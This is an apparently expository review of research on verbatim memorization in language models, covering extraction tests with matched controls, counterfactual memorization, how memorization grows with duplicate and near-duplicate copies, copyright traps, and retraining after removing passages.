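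With 5,000 controls and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, $K$ is 5, so a passage has to score higher than the fifth-highest control. If the model had not been trained on the passage, its score would come from the same distribution as the controls' scores and would be equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places. Its chance of landing in the top five would be 5/5,001, or just under 0.1%.

With $N$ controls, the lowest false-positive rate the test can support is $1/(N+1)$, or about 1% for 100 controls. The rate applies to each passage separately, so anyone who tests 5,000 unseen passages at 0.1% should expect about five false positives. A passage that scores below the threshold may still be memorized, since a different prompt might get the model to reproduce it.

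Cooper and colleagues applied this to OLMo 2 32B, using 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in its training data and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024, after the training data ends. Each prefix had 50 tokens, and the model used greedy decoding:

| Suffix length | Training passages reproduced | False-positive rate | False positives as a share of matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
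| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 5% |

About 24% of the apparent 10-token extractions are therefore false positives, although the comparison doesn't show which ones. The 5% figure for longer suffixes is too high because it comes from a single control that turned out to contain older text.

Short suffixes produce more matches than long ones, but those matches are weaker evidence of memorization. Cooper and colleagues scored each suffix by its probability and set thresholds that allowed 0.1% false positives. The threshold was 0.95 for 10-token suffixes, because many of the controls were so predictable, and about 0.000009 for 50-token suffixes. After subtracting the false-positive rate, they could attribute 1.06% of the 10-token suffixes and 2.64% of the 50-token suffixes to memorization.

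The result is only as good as the controls, which can fail in two ways:

- **The controls contain text the model has seen.** This raises the threshold and hides real memorization. Cooper and colleagues found that 12 of their 5,000 controls included older text. Removing them raised the measured memorization from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest setting, where the highest-scoring control alone sets the threshold.
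- **The controls are harder to predict than the passages under test.** This lowers the threshold and produces false claims of memorization. It is the more dangerous failure for boilerplate, because ordinary prose is much less predictable than a legal notice.

Testing a single document requires a slightly different comparison because there is no large population to sample from. For books, Cooper and colleagues scored every overlapping 50-token window and used a later book by the same author as the control. They removed quotations of older text from the control, then used its highest score as the threshold. This procedure has no certified false-positive rate.

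For Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024, these thresholds were between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$. By this standard, the model has memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and almost none of the thriller *Killer Instinct*. But a passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$ would take about $3 \times 10^{21}$ samples to appear, which is too many to run. With 100,000 samples per passage, only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is recoverable word for word. Cooper and colleagues therefore call a passage extractably memorized only if it is more probable than the controls and the model produces it within a realistic number of attempts.

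### Choosing controls for a licence or an agency story

Cooper and colleagues required control passages to be comparable to the passage being tested and unseen by the model in training. They worked with encyclopedia entries and books, but these two conditions also suggest how to test repeated text.

Controls are easier to find for agency stories because agencies publish so many. Good controls are stories from the same agency, on a similar subject and of similar length, published soon after the training data ends. Much later stories may contain names that are absent from the training data, which makes the stories harder to predict and results in a threshold that is too low. If the story under test appeared on many sites, the controls should have too, since widely reprinted stories may differ in style from local ones.

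The suffix should also come from the same part of each story. Agencies reuse background paragraphs, so a new story about a long-running trial may contain three sentences from last year. The tester should search an index of older web text for the controls' wording and discard any controls that match. The highest-scoring controls are worth checking first because they set the threshold.

The controls for a licence should be licences and notices first published after the training data ends, laid out in the same way, including any comment marks. New licences borrow clauses from old ones, so here too the tester has to remove the borrowed parts. The same licence with a different year and company name doesn't work as a control, because the model has seen nearly all of that text. It would score about as high as the original and hide the memorization.

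There may be only a few dozen suitable notices left. With fifty controls, a tester can't establish a false-positive rate below about 2%, so it may be more honest to report a single-document comparison. The tester can also add newly written legal text of other kinds, such as recent terms of use. Cooper and colleagues accept such looser controls when no close match exists, as with Sherlock Holmes stories, provided the tester reports what the controls were. A score many orders of magnitude above that of every control is still strong evidence that the model memorized the licence, but a licence that scores only slightly higher may just be more formulaic than the controls.

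To test whether a model has memorized a template's fixed wording, the tester must use templates that are new to the web as controls. To test whether it has memorized the details on one page, the tester can use pages from the same template with details the model has never seen, and should score only the tokens in the slots where those details appear.

### Training with and without a document

A matched comparison keeps the model the same and changes the text. The most direct alternative keeps the text the same and compares models that did and didn't train on it. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* defines the memorization of a document $x$ as

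$$\text{mem}(x) = \text{average accuracy on } x \text{ with } x \text{ in training} - \text{average accuracy on } x \text{ without it}.$$

Accuracy here is the share of tokens the model ranks first when given the true text up to that point. Comparing a single pair of models would be too noisy, because training involves a lot of randomness. So for each of three corpora, the researchers trained 400 small models of about 112 million parameters, training each model on a random quarter of 2.1 million documents. Each document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300, so the same 400 models could be used to score every document.

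The low scores of text with many copies follow from this design. Suppose a model predicts 95% of a story's tokens if it has seen at least one copy and 45% if it has seen none. Each copy has a one-in-four chance of being in a model's training data. For a story with $m$ copies, a model that lacks one particular copy also lacks all the others with probability $0.75^{m-1}$, so the score is $0.5 \times 0.75^{m-1}$:

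| Copies in the corpus | Score of each copy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.04 |
| 40 | less than 0.0001 |

A story on forty sites therefore scores almost zero, even if every one of the models can recite it.

The measured scores follow this pattern. Two news items about stock options, written from one template and differing mainly in the company, dates and prices, score about 0.036, while an ordinary news report about a Texas student's suspension scores 0.28. Among the roughly 38,000 RealNews articles with at least one near-duplicate, the correlation between the score and the number of near-duplicates is −0.39. In tests that count recited text, memorization instead rises with the number of copies.

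The same 400 models also show how one copy of a syndicated story affects predictions of another. One site's version of an AP report about the former pope Benedict XVI was in the training set, and a nearly identical version from another site was in the held-out set. Including the first version in training raised accuracy on the second by 12 percentage points, so a held-out copy of a syndicated story is a poor control.

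The prefix test shows whether a model can reproduce a passage, which is what matters to someone worried about the output. Counterfactual memorization measures how much the model's knowledge of the passage depends on one particular document. If a newspaper asks a developer to delete its copy of an AP story, a low counterfactual memorization score means that the deletion will change very little.

Measuring the combined effect of all copies of a passage requires training a model without the exact copies or the near-copies, because a model can still complete some passages when only the exact copies are removed.

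## How memorization grows with the number of copies

Language models almost never reproduce verbatim an ordinary passage that occurs once in their training data, but they reproduce many passages that occur hundreds of times. Studies consistently find that memorization increases with the number of copies, but they report very different curves between these extremes, mainly because they measure different things. The older studies relied on copies already on the web, while in later experiments researchers inserted the copies themselves.

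### Prompting a model with the start of a passage

Carlini and colleagues measured how often the GPT-Neo models complete passages that appear different numbers of times in the Pile. They counted copies with a suffix array and drew 1,000 passages from each of a series of narrow ranges, such as 6 to 8 or 724 to 861 copies. They sampled by range because highly repeated passages are so rare that 50,000 random draws would contain almost none. They repeated this for passage lengths up to 500 tokens, which gave them about 500,000 passages, and ran the prefix test on the last 50 tokens of each.

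Between 2 and 900 copies, the share of passages that the models complete rises roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of copies $d$:

$$\text{share completed} \approx a + b\log d.$$

The share of passages a model completes verbatim rises by about as many percentage points when the number of copies goes from 10 to 20 as when it goes from 100 to 200. Given 150 tokens of context, a model with 2.7 billion parameters completed 53.6% of passages that had 100 copies.

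Memorization grows in the same pattern with prompt length and model size. A model with ten times as many parameters completed 19 percentage points more of the passages, so doubling the size adds about 6 points. Larger models complete most of the passages that smaller ones do, and others as well. In one comparison, the smallest model completed 4,812 passages, and the largest completed 14,792, including all but 293 of those 4,812.

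These percentages come from a sample designed to over-represent repeated text. When Carlini and colleagues instead drew 1,000-token passages at random, the largest model completed 7% of them and the smallest 4%. GPT-2 XL, trained on different data, completed 2%.

Larger GPT-Neo models seem to complete more passages because they have memorized more, rather than because larger models predict all text better. If better prediction explained the increase, larger GPT-2 models would also have completed many more of the Pile passages than smaller ones, but they completed hardly more.

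GPT-2 is less useful for interpreting the effect of copies, because it was probably trained on the most common boilerplate too. A passage with 800 copies in the Pile is likely to be a licence, a template or a piece of standard code, while one with 8 copies may be a news paragraph. Some of the rise in memorization could therefore come from the kind of text that people repeat.

### Generating text without a prompt

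Kandpal and colleagues had models generate text without a prompt and counted how often each 100-character training passage appeared in the output. They scaled the counts to represent output as large as the training data. A model that had memorized its training data perfectly would then output a passage with $d$ copies $d$ times. On a log-log plot of output count against number of copies, its results would lie on a straight line with a slope of 1.

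The real models, which had between 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters, produced far less training text than that, but their curves were steeper. On average, a passage with 10 copies appeared about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one. If the number of appearances grows as $d^k$, then

$$k = \frac{\log 1000}{\log 10} = 3.$$

The slope over this range is therefore about 3, and doubling the number of copies multiplies the appearances by $2^3 = 8$.

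A slope of 3 can't continue indefinitely. Suppose a passage with one copy would appear 0.0001 times in an output the size of the training data. At a slope of 3, a passage with 10 copies would appear 0.1 times and one with 100 copies would appear 100 times, as expected from perfect memorization. Beyond 100 copies, the curve has to flatten unless the model generates the passage more often than it appears in the training data.

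Memorization rose steeply with the number of copies for different passage lengths, model sizes and sampling methods. Models recited more training text when sampling only from the most probable tokens, but they still hardly ever reproduced passages with few copies.

Doubling the number of epochs (complete passes over the data) doubled how often the model saw each passage, but it had a smaller effect than the slope of 3 might suggest. Appearances roughly tripled at every number of copies. One possible reason is that extra epochs repeat all the training data, so a passage's share of it stays the same, whereas extra copies of a single passage raise its share.

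### Why the two curves differ

The prefix test scores each passage as a pass or a fail, while the frequency of unprompted text reflects every change in probability. Take a made-up passage of 25 tokens. After a certain number of copies, the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.6, and after some more copies 0.8. The chance of sampling the whole passage, once the model has started it, goes from

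$$0.6^{25} \approx 0.000003 \quad\text{to}\quad 0.8^{25} \approx 0.004,$$

which is an increase by a factor of about 1,300. The prefix test shows no change at all, because a token with a probability above one half always ranks first. The passage passes both times.

Without a prompt, a model has to produce the opening of a passage as well as the continuation. Extra copies make both more likely, and the two effects multiply. In the prefix test, the tester supplies the opening, so the curve from Carlini and colleagues is the better guide to whether someone who has the first paragraph of a news story could get the next one. The curve from Kandpal and colleagues describes what a model is likely to output when nobody has asked for a particular text.

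Even the prefix test can give a curve of a different shape. Borec, Sadler and Schlangen (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of Nucleus Sampling on Mitigating Text Memorization*, took about 500,000 web documents and chose how often each would occur. Most occurred once, and 280 documents occurred at each count from 2 to 30. They then fine-tuned two small GPT-Neo models on the collection, which means training an existing model further on new data. With greedy decoding, the models recited these shares of the documents:

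| Copies | 125 million parameters | 350 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 0% | 10% |
| 15 | 10% | 35% |
| 20 | 69% | 75% |
| 25 | 97% | 93% |
| 30 | 99% | 99% |

The smaller model goes from reciting almost nothing to reciting almost everything within about a dozen extra copies. A single copy can matter in this range, since the share recited rose from 4.1% at 13 copies to 9% at 14. The gradual increase that Carlini and colleagues found may be an average of many steep curves like these, which rise at different numbers of copies for different kinds of passage.

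### Inserting passages at random

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that repetition itself causes memorization. They trained open models from scratch, with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters, on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. For each combination of model size and token count, they trained one model on web text alone and another on the same text with added material, including passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies and test questions. They randomly assigned each added text to occur 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times.

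In the Pile, the number of copies depends on the kind of text. Programmers copy licences, for example, because of what they are. In Hubble, the number of copies is random, so passages with 256 copies are on average as predictable, long and well written as passages with none. They are also alike on average in any property that nobody measured. If models then predict the passages with 256 copies much better, and the gap is too large to be due to chance, the extra copies must be the cause.

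To keep the copy counts accurate, the team removed 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the added texts and inserted each copy as a complete document. The additions made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one, and did not reduce the models' general ability.

Wei and colleagues report their most detailed figures as membership inference scores. Membership inference is a test that guesses from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. The simplest version uses the loss, and its score is the probability that a randomly chosen inserted passage has a lower loss than a randomly chosen passage left out. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For passages from little-read books, the models trained on 500 billion tokens gave these scores:

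| Copies inserted | 8 billion parameters | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters, no insertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.522 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.504 | 0.486 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.552 | 0.495 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 0.730 | 0.540 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.545 |

The model in the last column never saw any of the passages, so its scores show how much the score varies by chance. They range from 0.486 to 0.545, so the 8-billion-parameter model's 0.539 for a single copy is no evidence of memorization. The effect is clear at 16 copies. The 1-billion-parameter model needs 64 copies to reach the score that the 8-billion-parameter model reaches with 16.

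These scores show that a passage has affected the model, which takes far fewer copies than it takes for the model to reproduce the passage word for word. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, the loss on Wikipedia passages was already measurably lower at 4 copies. The number of passages the model could continue word for word from the first 50 tokens began to rise only at 16 copies.

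In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, Von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) measured extraction directly. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on about 103 billion tokens, including book excerpts that occurred between 1 and 128 times. They measured how predictable each excerpt was to a model that had not seen it, then gave every copy count a similar mix of easy and hard excerpts. They counted a 32-token continuation as extractable if the trained model assigned it a probability of at least 0.1% after 100 tokens of context. With ordinary training, extraction grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, as Carlini and colleagues had found.

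Across all copy counts, the model's continuations met this standard in 3,279 of 337,200 test windows, or about 1%. Most windows started at random points inside an excerpt, and the model did significantly better on windows at the beginning of an excerpt.

The curve also depends on the training method. Many coding models are trained partly by filling in the middle, which moves the middle section of each document to the end and has the model predict it from the text on both sides. When Von Arx and Dieudonné cut each copy at different points, extraction grew roughly in proportion to the number of copies. Extraction was lower than with ordinary training at small counts and higher at 128 copies. Varying the cuts probably slows memorization at small counts because the passage is arranged differently in each copy.

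These experiments show that repetition causes memorization, but none of them measured how memorization of boilerplate grows with the number of copies. The inserted texts were mostly ordinary prose in their own documents, whereas a licence notice appears at the top of thousands of different files. A model may need more or fewer copies to memorize a formulaic notice than to memorize a page from a novel.

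### The size of the corpus

The effect of a given number of copies depends on the size of the corpus. In Hubble, the two corpora received the same insertions, so 16 copies meant one per 6 billion tokens in the smaller corpus and one per 31 billion in the larger. On nearly every test, memorization rose more slowly with the number of copies in the larger corpus. Wei and colleagues call this dilution and conclude that the risk of memorization depends on how frequent a text is relative to the whole corpus. Comparing two corpus sizes shows the direction of the effect, but does not establish that five times as much data exactly cancels out five times as many copies.

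Dilution helps explain why the models of Borec and colleagues reproduced nearly everything at 30 copies, while a much larger GPT-Neo model completed only about half of the passages with 100 copies in the Pile. The fine-tuning collection was 4.4 GB and the Pile is 825 GB, so 30 copies in the collection are more than fifty times as dense as 100 copies in the Pile. Density is unlikely to be the whole reason, because fine-tuning also differs from training a model from scratch.

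Recent commercial models train on far more text than Hubble did. Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens, so 480 copies in its corpus have the same density as 16 copies in Hubble's larger corpus. If only density mattered, a story on forty sites would be safe from memorization. But commercial models are also much larger, and larger models memorize from fewer copies. Developers may also include some pages several times, so the model could see the story more than forty times.

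A larger corpus dilutes a repeated text only if the number of copies stays fixed. That may be true of a private document that leaked once, but the number often grows for syndicated and boilerplate text. Additional web crawls contain more copies of the same licence notices, cookie notices and agency stories, so their share of the corpus may not fall at all.

### Updates and forgetting during training

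A model trains on the copies of a passage at different times, possibly weeks apart, and the updates in between come from other text. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) examined the effect of a single exposure in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, the study behind the Stanford blog post. They continued training saved versions of the Pythia models twice, once on the original data and once with new passages inserted. The passages came from web text published after the Pile, so the models could not have trained on them before.

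After one exposure to a passage, the model with 6.9 billion parameters could recite at most about 12 tokens of it on average. Its recall peaked 25 to 100 updates after the exposure, probably because the training software carries part of each update over into later ones. The 12-token result came from training with small batches of 128 examples per update. The model recited less with larger batches, in which the passage contributes a smaller share of each update. Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024.

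Models memorized longer stretches of text with more exposures. A 2.8-billion-parameter model recited more after 20 exposures than a 160-million-parameter model did after 40. With the same number of exposures, versions saved later in training memorized more than earlier ones. Passages with shuffled tokens were usually harder to memorize.

Wei and colleagues tested the effect of timing by training 1-billion-parameter models with all the copies placed in one part of the run. When the copies came only in the first quarter, the model had not memorized the texts by the end of training. Placing them only in the last quarter led to more memorization than spreading the same copies over the whole run. In versions saved during training, memorization rose as the copies arrived, peaked after the last one, and then faded.

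A simple calculation shows how forgetting could produce both the timing effect and dilution. Suppose each copy adds one unit to the trace of a passage, and the trace halves every 6,000 updates. Hubble's shorter run had 48,000 updates and its longer run about 240,000. Sixteen copies then leave the following:

| When the 16 copies arrive | Trace at the end of training |
|---|---|
| Spread over 48,000 updates | 3.4 |
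| Only in the last quarter of 48,000 updates | 9.0 |
| Only in the first quarter of 48,000 updates | 0.14 |
| Spread over 240,000 updates | 1.2 |

The halving time is invented, but the results fall in the same order as Hubble's. Real training is less regular. Developers usually make the updates smaller towards the end, which weakens the effect of late copies but also slows forgetting.

In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied what causes the forgetting. At many points in Pythia's training, they estimated how an update would change the loss on a passage, and separated the effect of the passage itself from the effect of all the other data. They compared memorized passages with more than five copies, memorized passages with five or fewer, and passages the model had not memorized.

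Memorized passages responded more strongly to their own copies. The team measured how closely the update from a copy of a passage matches the direction that lowers the loss on that passage, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no effect. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average was 0.3 to 0.4 for memorized passages with many copies, about 0.25 for those with few, and about 0.18 for the rest.

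Updates on other text tended to raise the loss steadily only for the memorized passages with many copies. This began very early in training, and each new copy partly reversed the increase since the last one. The effect was weaker in larger models, which may be why they need fewer copies. The evidence is limited because it comes from 32 passages in each group and from simulated updates that leave out part of the real training procedure.

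The same study found that much of the memorization forms early. Less than a tenth of the way through training, the model already ranked the correct token first for more than 80% of the tokens in the memorized passages. Copies of a passage that is common in the Pile keep appearing until the end of training, so the model has no long gap in which to forget it. In Hubble, by contrast, models forgot texts that they saw only early on.

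Pythia's developers expected their models to memorize more of the data that came late in training, but at first they found no such effect, according to *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on the training process. Duplication may also explain this result. If the passages a model reproduces have copies throughout training, the position of any one copy should matter little.

The timing of copies during training does matter when researchers control it. In fine-tuning experiments, *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) reports that a planted string left a stronger trace when all its appearances came later, with their number and relative spacing unchanged. In a separate set-up with models that handle both images and text, the gap between two appearances mattered even when the last one came at the same time. The order of the training data also remains detectable in finished models.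 In *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, Potts (2026) describes a test that compares one model's training order with the probabilities a second model gives to the same texts. A correlation indicates that the second model derives from the first, even after further fine-tuning.

### Passages that do not fit the curve

Carlini and colleagues found that memorization did not rise steadily with the number of copies in T5, a family of models that learn by filling in deleted words. They counted a passage as memorized if the model restored every missing token. T5 memorized at least 6.2% of the passages with 138 to 158 copies but less than 5.1% of those with 159 to 196, a difference too large to be chance. Most of the passages with 138 to 158 copies were mainly blank space, which is easy to restore. The dip therefore reflects the kind of text in each range, a problem that random insertion avoids.

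T5 also memorized much less overall. Its 3-billion-parameter version restored 3.5% of passages with 100 copies, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 53.6%. The two tests are too different for an exact comparison, but they show that copy count alone can't predict whether a model has memorized a passage.

Some passages occur thousands of times and still fail the prefix test. Besides the Apache header with the extra comment slashes, Carlini and colleagues list these cases:

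- A page about renting dumpsters occurs 5,652 times. The largest GPT-Neo model continued with similar questions for the customer in different words.
- A software warning occurs 3,556 times. The model gave the warning correctly, then named a file on a different website.
- A catalogue record for the painter J. M. W. Turner occurs 3,030 times. The model gave the right name and gender but the wrong record number.

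In the last two cases, the model had learned the fixed wording but filled a slot with a different value. The prefix test counts this as a failure even if that value is also in the training data. At 100 copies, 15.8% of outputs in one test matched the expected continuation, but 32.6% occurred somewhere in the training data. The gap reached 28 percentage points at 2,200 copies. The curve for templates may therefore flatten at high counts partly because of how the test scores outputs.

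Whether a borderline passage counts as memorized can also depend on the computer used. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce 10% to 20% of the passages that earlier researchers had recorded as memorized by Pythia. Only a small fraction of the tokens differed, probably because of tiny numerical differences between machines.

At the other extreme, models recite some passages that seem to occur only two or three times. Carlini and colleagues found that these are usually easy to continue, such as a numbered list of software tests. Huang and colleagues read the rarest passages that Pythia 6.9B appeared to have memorized, each occurring less than once in 5 million training examples, and sorted them by type:

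| Type of passage | Share |
|---|---|
| Template whose variable parts are usually in the prompt | 54% |
| Variant of another text, with different spacing, punctuation or wording | 21% |
| Sequence that continues itself, such as ordered numbers | 17% |
| Combination of common patterns | 8% |

In these cases, either the exact search missed copies that differ by a few words, or the model could already produce the text before seeing it. Three quarters of them were templates or variants, so boilerplate accounts for much of the apparent memorization from a few copies.

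Eichin and colleagues removed code and self-repeating sequences from their sample and still found memorized passages with five copies or fewer. But the loss on these passages fell below that of the comparison passages within the first 1,000 updates, less than 1% of training. If copies are spread randomly through training, there is at most about a 5% chance that a passage with five copies has appeared by then. The early difference must therefore come mostly from something other than the counted copies, such as predictable wording or near-copies missing from the count.

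One copy can still have a measurable effect on tasks that require much less memorization than reciting a paragraph, such as choosing or supplying a short answer. In Hubble, models trained on 100 billion tokens answered questions from three standard test sets more accurately if the question and its answer had appeared once in the training data.

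## Copies that differ by a few words

Altered copies of a passage also help a language model memorize the original, though usually less than exact copies do. This matters most for agency stories and templates, because their copies are rarely identical. If only exact copies helped, a model would be unlikely to memorize any version of a paragraph that forty sites had each edited differently, because each version would appear only once.

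### Planting altered copies

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, were studying copyright traps. These are unique passages that a publisher hides in its pages to find out later whether a developer trained a model on them. A trap needs many copies to work, but deduplication removes identical ones, so the team tested whether altered copies would do:

1. They used a language model to write 100 passages of 100 tokens each.
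2. For each passage, they made nine altered versions by replacing $R$ randomly chosen tokens with others that fit the context.
3. They scattered the original and its nine versions through one of 100 public-domain books. They then trained CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on all the books for one epoch.
4. They compared the model's loss on the 100 originals with its loss on 100 similar passages it had not seen, after adjusting for how predictable each passage was to another model.

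This gave the following membership inference scores:

| Planted text | Score |
|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| Original and nine versions, $R=4$ | 0.87 |
| Original and nine versions, $R=8$ | 0.84 |
| Original and nine versions, $R=16$ | 0.78 |
| Original and nine versions, $R=32$ | 0.68 |
| One copy | 0.59 |

If the altered versions had contributed nothing, the score would have stayed at about 0.59. Predictable wording can't explain the difference, because the unseen passages came from the same source. When the team spaced four replacements evenly, the longest run of text that any two versions shared averaged only 41 tokens, so a substring search for 50-token repeats would usually miss the altered versions.

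### How much an altered copy counts

It is hard to tell from these scores how many exact copies an altered one is worth, because the score levels off as it approaches 1. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, solved this by also training models on different numbers of exact copies. They then looked up the number of exact copies, $\nu$, that gives the same score as one original and nine altered versions. Each altered version counts for

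$$\rho = \frac{\nu-1}{9}$$

exact copies. In one run with ten tokens replaced, GPT-Neo 1.3B reached the score of 6.36 exact copies, so $\rho$ was 5.36/9, or about 0.60. The average over five runs was 0.65.

The paper's headline figure is that an altered copy can count for as much as 0.8 of an exact one. GPT-Neo's result was close to this when five tokens in 100 were replaced, while a copy with a single replacement counted for about 0.9. With half the tokens replaced, $\rho$ was still between 0.13 and 0.19 across the four models tested, with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The values hardly changed with the learning rate or the type of membership test.

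Newspapers often cut text from the beginning or end of a story, which probably preserves more of the effect on memorization than scattered changes do. When Shilov and colleagues removed tokens only from the start or end of a passage, $\rho$ stayed higher than when they removed the same number from throughout it. It also stayed fairly high when they inserted random tokens between 20-token pieces of a passage, at 0.83 with one token between pieces and 0.70 with ten. Scattering the same pieces through the books gave 0.48, so much of the effect comes from short shared phrases, and the rest comes from those phrases appearing near each other.

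Changing the order lowered $\rho$ more. When the team shuffled pieces of a passage so that 10% of its token pairs were in the opposite order, $\rho$ fell to about 0.53. If a newspaper rearranges a story's paragraphs, a model may still easily memorize the wording of each one but be less likely to reproduce the whole story in order.

The team also tested recitation by giving GPT-Neo 2.7B the first 50 tokens of each original and comparing its continuation with the true one, using a measure where 1 means identical. The average similarity was 0.34 after ten exact copies, 0.20 after one original and nine versions with ten replacements each, and 0.11 after a single copy. The altered versions produced about 40% of the gain that nine extra exact copies did. This is a reason not to treat $\rho$ as a measure of how much text a model will recite. However, the 40% is not directly comparable with a $\rho$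 of 0.65, because similarity may rise slowly over the first few copies and faster after that.

### Wording and meaning

Memorization seems to depend more on the exact words of a passage than on its meaning. With ten words replaced by ones that suited the context, $\rho$ was 0.65. Using ten random replacements reduced it to 0.54, and using fifteen suitable ones instead reduced it slightly more, to 0.52.

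Paraphrases had a much weaker effect. Shilov and colleagues asked three chat models to reword the passages and counted how many four-token runs each paraphrase shared with its original:

| Model that wrote the paraphrases | Average shared four-token runs | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.7 | 0.13 |
| Mistral 7B | 15.5 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 0.34 |

The paraphrases that kept more of the original wording contributed more to memorization. Even GPT-4o's paraphrases contributed less than copies with 15 random replacements, which had a $\rho$ of 0.43. Altered copies of nonsensical passages contributed about as much as altered copies of ordinary prose.

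A press release that forty newsrooms rewrite thoroughly should therefore add much less to memorization than one they lightly edit. Lightly edited text can contribute nearly as much as exact copies, but the paraphrases in the experiment did not. Imperial College London's own summary, *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026), blurs this distinction by saying that both partially modified and reworded text can contribute nearly as much as exact copies.

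Larger models may depend less on wording. The models in this experiment were small, and the team trained them further on the planted text instead of training them from scratch. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that documents with the same meaning, such as translations, act increasingly like exact duplicates as models become more capable, in that they give the model redundant training signals. This doesn't necessarily mean that a translation helps the model recite the original word for word.

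### An effective number of copies

The values of $\rho$ allow a rough estimate of how many exact copies a group of altered ones is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n_{\text{exact}} + \sum_i \rho_i,$$

where the sum covers every altered copy. Suppose forty sites carry the same 100-token paragraph of an agency story, and twelve of them print it unchanged. The numbers of sites below are invented, and the values of $\rho$ are those for GPT-Neo 1.3B:

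| Tokens changed | Sites | $\rho$ | Equivalent exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 1 | 12.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.91 | 9.1 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.78 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.65 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.45 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.4 |
| Total | 40 | | 32.3 |

An exact search finds 12 copies, but by this estimate the model learns about as much as it would from 32.

This approximation assumes that the contributions add up, although the experiment never used more than ten copies of a passage. It also treats newspaper edits like random replacements. The total applies to one wording, so if ten newspapers all change "said Tuesday" to "said on Tuesday", that version has its own exact copies and its own total.

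For a template, the estimate also combines the fixed wording with the details that fill the slots. The fixed wording occurs on every page, so the model trains on it once per page. The details may occur on only one page, and training on the other pages doesn't help the model memorize them. A template with hundreds of pages can therefore have a high effective count even though the model can't reproduce any one page's details. It is better to count the fixed wording and the details separately.

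The Hubble experiments, which controlled the number of copies, are a better guide for interpreting an effective count than the curve that Carlini and colleagues measured in the Pile. Carlini and colleagues counted only exact copies, and many of their passages probably had altered copies too. Shilov and colleagues sampled 2,000 repeated passages from a version of the Pile without its copyrighted parts. Almost 30% had at least one near-copy that differed in at most four of 100 tokens, and 10% had more of these near-copies than exact copies. The true figures are probably higher, because the search covered only near-copies that were themselves repeated.

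Near-copies are even more common around the most repeated text. In their later paper, Shilov and colleagues examined SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens whose compilers had already removed near-duplicate documents. They chose 100 passages with about 1,000 exact copies each, searched 5% of the corpus for near-copies and scaled up the results. On average, a passage had about 4,000 further copies within 14 token edits, and more than 20,000 within 50. The team gives a $\rho$ of 0.6 to 1.0 for the closer group, so those 4,000 add the equivalent of 2,400 to 4,000 exact copies to the 1,000 that an exact search would find.

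Templates produce many of these near-copies. For example, many Wikipedia articles on French communes have almost the same text apart from the name and a few facts. The team estimated that removing text that shares a 50-token run with a passage would still leave about 2,500 near-copies within 20 edits of it. These figures are for text that is already highly repeated, and the team did not expect randomly chosen passages to have many near-copies.

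### Removing a passage and training again

If near-copies help a model memorize a passage, the model may still recite it after someone has removed every exact copy from the training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested this as follows:

1. They trained a model from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.
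2. They prompted it with the first 25 tokens of every document and recorded the cases in which greedy decoding gave exactly the next 25. A model with 1.6 billion parameters completed 151,598 passages.
3. They removed every exact occurrence of these 50-token passages from the corpus.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on the remaining text and gave it the same prompts.

The new model still completed about 40% of the removed passages. The share was similar across four model sizes, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. The team then repeated the experiment with stricter removal, deleting any stretch of text that shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with a removed passage. The share fell each time, reaching about 1% with the 5-token rule.

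Near-duplicates explained most of the remaining completions. Liu and colleagues picked some of the passages at random, searched the original corpus for similar text, and found near-duplicates of every one that the removal had missed. One removed passage was a version of the US Declaration of Independence with "(and women)" added after "all men". Removing that version does not remove the standard text, which continues in the same way.

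Other completions followed a pattern, such as a list of months or a table of bulk discounts. These made up a larger share of the remaining completions as the removal became stricter. With the 5-token rule, the model still completed sequences such as Roman numerals. The team found no case in which a model produced a removed passage without either similar text or a recognizable pattern to work from.

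Templates are especially common among the passages that survived exact removal. Of the 20 random examples the paper prints, at least 13 are filled-in templates, including study-guide citations, moon-phase pages and surname pages. On one genealogy site, every surname page has the same sentence about the community that maintains the family history. Removing the Newland family's version leaves those for other families, and the model can copy "Newland" from the prompt. None of the 20 examples is a news story, so the experiment is better evidence about templates than about agency copy.

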